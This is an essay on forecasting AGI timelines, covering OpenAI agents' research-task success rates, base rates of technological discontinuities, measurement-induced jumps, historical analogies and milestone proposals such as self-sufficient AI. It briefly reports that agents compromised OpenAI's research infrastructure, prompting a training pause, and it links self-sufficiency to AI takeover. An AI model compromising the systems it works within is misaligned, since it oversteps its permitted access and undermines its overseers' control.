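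### Automating AI research by degrees

OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents finish the research tasks that staff hand to them, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI gives these figures:

| How long the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid progress, but some of it may come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A team that split its tasks evenly between the two would have a 52% success rate. If it moved to three monitoring tasks for every coding task, its success rate would rise to 65.5% even if the agents had not improved.

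Between those two measurements, on September 6, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research work, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement puts a binary label on a gradual measure. The definition doesn't set a success rate or limit how much people can help, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. Someone who expected an intern to finish at least half of such tasks alone would still have said in October that the goal had not been met.

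OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In its September figures, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents produced, and the company expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' time. When its staff sampled ideas from GPT-6 Astra's development, they credited those ideas to people. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights about training.

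The effect on the overall pace is harder to measure. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. If AI caused the whole speedup and research behaved like a pile of uranium, *k* would be about 0.5. Nobody knows whether research behaves that way, and the gains may not carry over to work without clear goals. Still, the figure fits Christiano's picture of a mediocre self-improver that arrives before a great one.

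People may also deliberately slow the process. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for voluntary slowdowns by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. In July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Fear of a threshold could delay AGI by leading to longer pauses, even if no threshold exists.

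### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts tried to measure how common jumps are across technologies. Suppose a quantity that had been rising by 2 a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate, so AI Impacts counts a discontinuity of 95 years. It calls a jump robust if it judges that the new figure is clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

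| Result | Number of trends |
|---|---|
| Examined | 38 (37 in an earlier count) |
| At least one jump of ten years or more | 20 |
| At least one jump of a century or more | 15 |
| At least one robust jump of a century or more | 12 |

Ten events produced the robust jumps of more than a century, and another five produced smaller robust ones. Four of the ten were faster ways to cross the Atlantic: two telegraph cables, the nonstop flight and the first intercontinental missile. Another four were unusually large projects: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge and the Paris Gun, which German forces used to shell Paris in 1918. Only the other two, the atomic bomb and the superconductor, came from new discoveries in physics.

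AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound. Sempere later looked at 50 technologies, a sample that seemed random enough, and found a plausible big discontinuity in 12 (24%). That is much higher than the 5% others had been using in a discussion of AI. But Sempere judged most cases by impression, without measuring a trend, and one of the 12 was only a "maybe".

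Some of the 12 look doubtful. Petroleum counts because people suddenly used much more of it, which happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one. The transistor counts because of a new type invented in 1959, but computing power per dollar grew at almost the same rate before and after.

Another participant accepted 24% as the chance of a big jump somewhere in a technology's history, but pointed out that the question for AI is whether one will happen near human level. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, or about a 1% chance in a given decade. That figure is probably too low for modern technology, because it includes centuries of slow progress and poor records. It also doesn't account for any specific reason to expect a jump, such as AI that improves itself.

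The lack of jumps is less reassuring for a technology that is already improving quickly, because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. For a time horizon that doubles every 129 days, a ten-year jump would be 28 doublings, enough to go from 12 hours to about two million working years. AI could transform whole industries without any jump that AI Impacts would count. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in computer chess ratings between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and helped start the current AI boom, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

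### Jumps that come from the measure

The arithmetic behind speech recognition's sudden usefulness applies to any long task. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises success on the whole task from 0.5% to 60%. The change can look sudden even if the error rate simply halves every year:

| Year | Errors per step | Average steps per error | Success on the whole task |
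|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 40 | 28% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 80 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.625% | 160 | 73% |

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", such as multi-digit arithmetic, that small language models lacked and that appeared abruptly in larger ones. The next year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring caused most of the abruptness. Over 92% of the claimed cases on one large set of tests involved two scoring methods, both of which gave no partial credit. When the three researchers gave language models credit for getting some digits right, the sudden gains in arithmetic became smooth.

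In 2024, however, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models scored no better than chance on some tasks until their average error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. So the choice of measure explains many apparent jumps in AI, but probably not all of them.

Such a jump is real for users who need all 50 steps done correctly, but a forecaster who tracks errors per step can predict it. Human help also makes the change more gradual, because a 50-step task with one mistake can still succeed if a person catches the mistake.

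Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of the average time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system stops failing. METR's time horizon is similar. If it became infinite, AI could do tasks like those in METR's tests with perfect reliability at any length, but it might still be worse than people at learning new skills.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend the forecaster assumes. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fits the earlier ships better.

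A trend may also break by changing pace rather than jumping. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. For models without step-by-step reasoning, the rate was 6 points a year. A goal 30 points away would take five years at the slower pace and just over two at the faster one.

### Comparing AI with past thresholds

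The atomic bomb is a poor guide to how AI will develop. Its huge jump in explosive power came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and nobody has identified a comparable gap between today's AI and AGI. Nobody had a weak nuclear weapon in 1944, while people already use AI systems that meet some definitions of AGI. One commenter on Korzekwa's essay argued that measurements of atomic masses would have predicted the bomb's power far better than any trend in explosives. That is a good reason to study mechanisms as well as trends, but AI researchers have no equivalent measurements.

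The Chicago pile is a better comparison. It had a real threshold, but the physicists approached it in small steps, counted neutrons as they went, and predicted closely when the reaction would sustain itself. AI companies would need something similar to measure. Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic may be the most useful of these comparisons. Airplanes' speed didn't count toward the crossing record until they had the range to make the trip. Similarly, an AI agent's speed and low price are worth much less to an employer if someone has to watch it constantly. Once agents are reliable enough to work alone, businesses could benefit from years of earlier gains in speed and price all at once. A forecaster can track reliability, just as someone before 1919 could have tracked range.

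AI might also resemble the *Great Eastern*, if progress mostly means building bigger versions of what already exists. One company could then cause a jump by spending far more than anyone else on a training run. Korzekwa considers this possible but unlikely, because the AI capabilities people worry about are much more valuable than a building's height, so companies have more reason to keep up with what the technology allows.

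The main lesson of the 1903 airplane is that people will have to agree on a definition of AGI before they can agree on its date.

A reader objected that AI might instead develop as computers or cell phones did, without big jumps. Korzekwa, who had already called the sample biased, replied that the objection was basically right. The sample, and arguably the whole reference class, may depend on sharp thresholds that are irrelevant to AI, because there may never be a clear "first version" of an AI that changes the world.

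Flight and the bomb are still useful comparisons in ways that don't depend on a sharp date. Birds showed that flight was possible long before anyone managed it, and human brains show that general intelligence is possible. Experts can also be very wrong about timing, even about their own work. Wilbur Wright later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before the Chicago pile. Experts can also be too optimistic, as the Georgetown team was when it expected to solve machine translation within five years.

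First versions of a technology usually work badly, so the first system that deserves to be called AGI may be too slow, expensive or unreliable for most uses.

None of this shows when AGI will arrive. Anyone who estimates that date from a table of durations, such as 3 years for flight or 15 for the bomb, is assuming that AGI will also have a single completion date.

### Forecasting named events instead

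Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks people should stop using the term AGI and name the specific change they expect. She suggests four milestones, each of which is still hard to date:

| Milestone | Why it would matter | Why it is hard to date |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | It could start an intelligence explosion | People may keep doing a small part of the work |
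| AI as adaptable as people | It could cause massive, permanent job loss | Adaptability has no agreed unit |
| Self-sufficient AI | It would no longer need people | Nobody can run the full test |
| Conscious AI | People should treat it differently | Researchers have no agreed test |

Cotra proposed a detailed version of the third milestone in January 2026. Under this version, a population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. That would require robots to run power plants, mine raw materials and make chips, and the systems would eventually have to invent new technology. Cotra thought AI systems might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

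This target has advantages over AGI. It is hard to water down, and it bears directly on whether AI could take over the world, since systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would soon stop working. But Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do a few jobs and nobody knows how easily AI could replace them. The test is also hypothetical, so observers would have to infer the result from how much of the supply chain runs without people.

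Changing the milestone also changes which duration base rates apply. Self-sufficient AI needs factories and power plants as well as capable software, so the decades that steam power and electrification took to spread become more relevant. Cotra doubts that AI would take nearly as long. She expects companies that make AI and chips to automate their own work as fast as they can, with at most a couple of years between having the necessary capabilities and using them widely. A skeptic might expect that step to take decades. People can investigate that disagreement, which makes it more useful than one about the meaning of "AGI".

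Another option is to forecast a graded measure instead of a binary milestone. METR (2026) proposes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI at a given kind of research. METR tests it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. A forecaster could choose a budget in advance and predict when the horizon will pass it. Because the measure includes cost, it fits Davidson's definition better than most test scores do, though it covers only one kind of work at a time.

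OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 would be much easier to forecast if it were defined in similar detail. The company could publish a fixed list of tasks now, the success rate it requires, and the amount of human help it allows. Without those terms, outsiders will have to rely mostly on OpenAI's own announcement.
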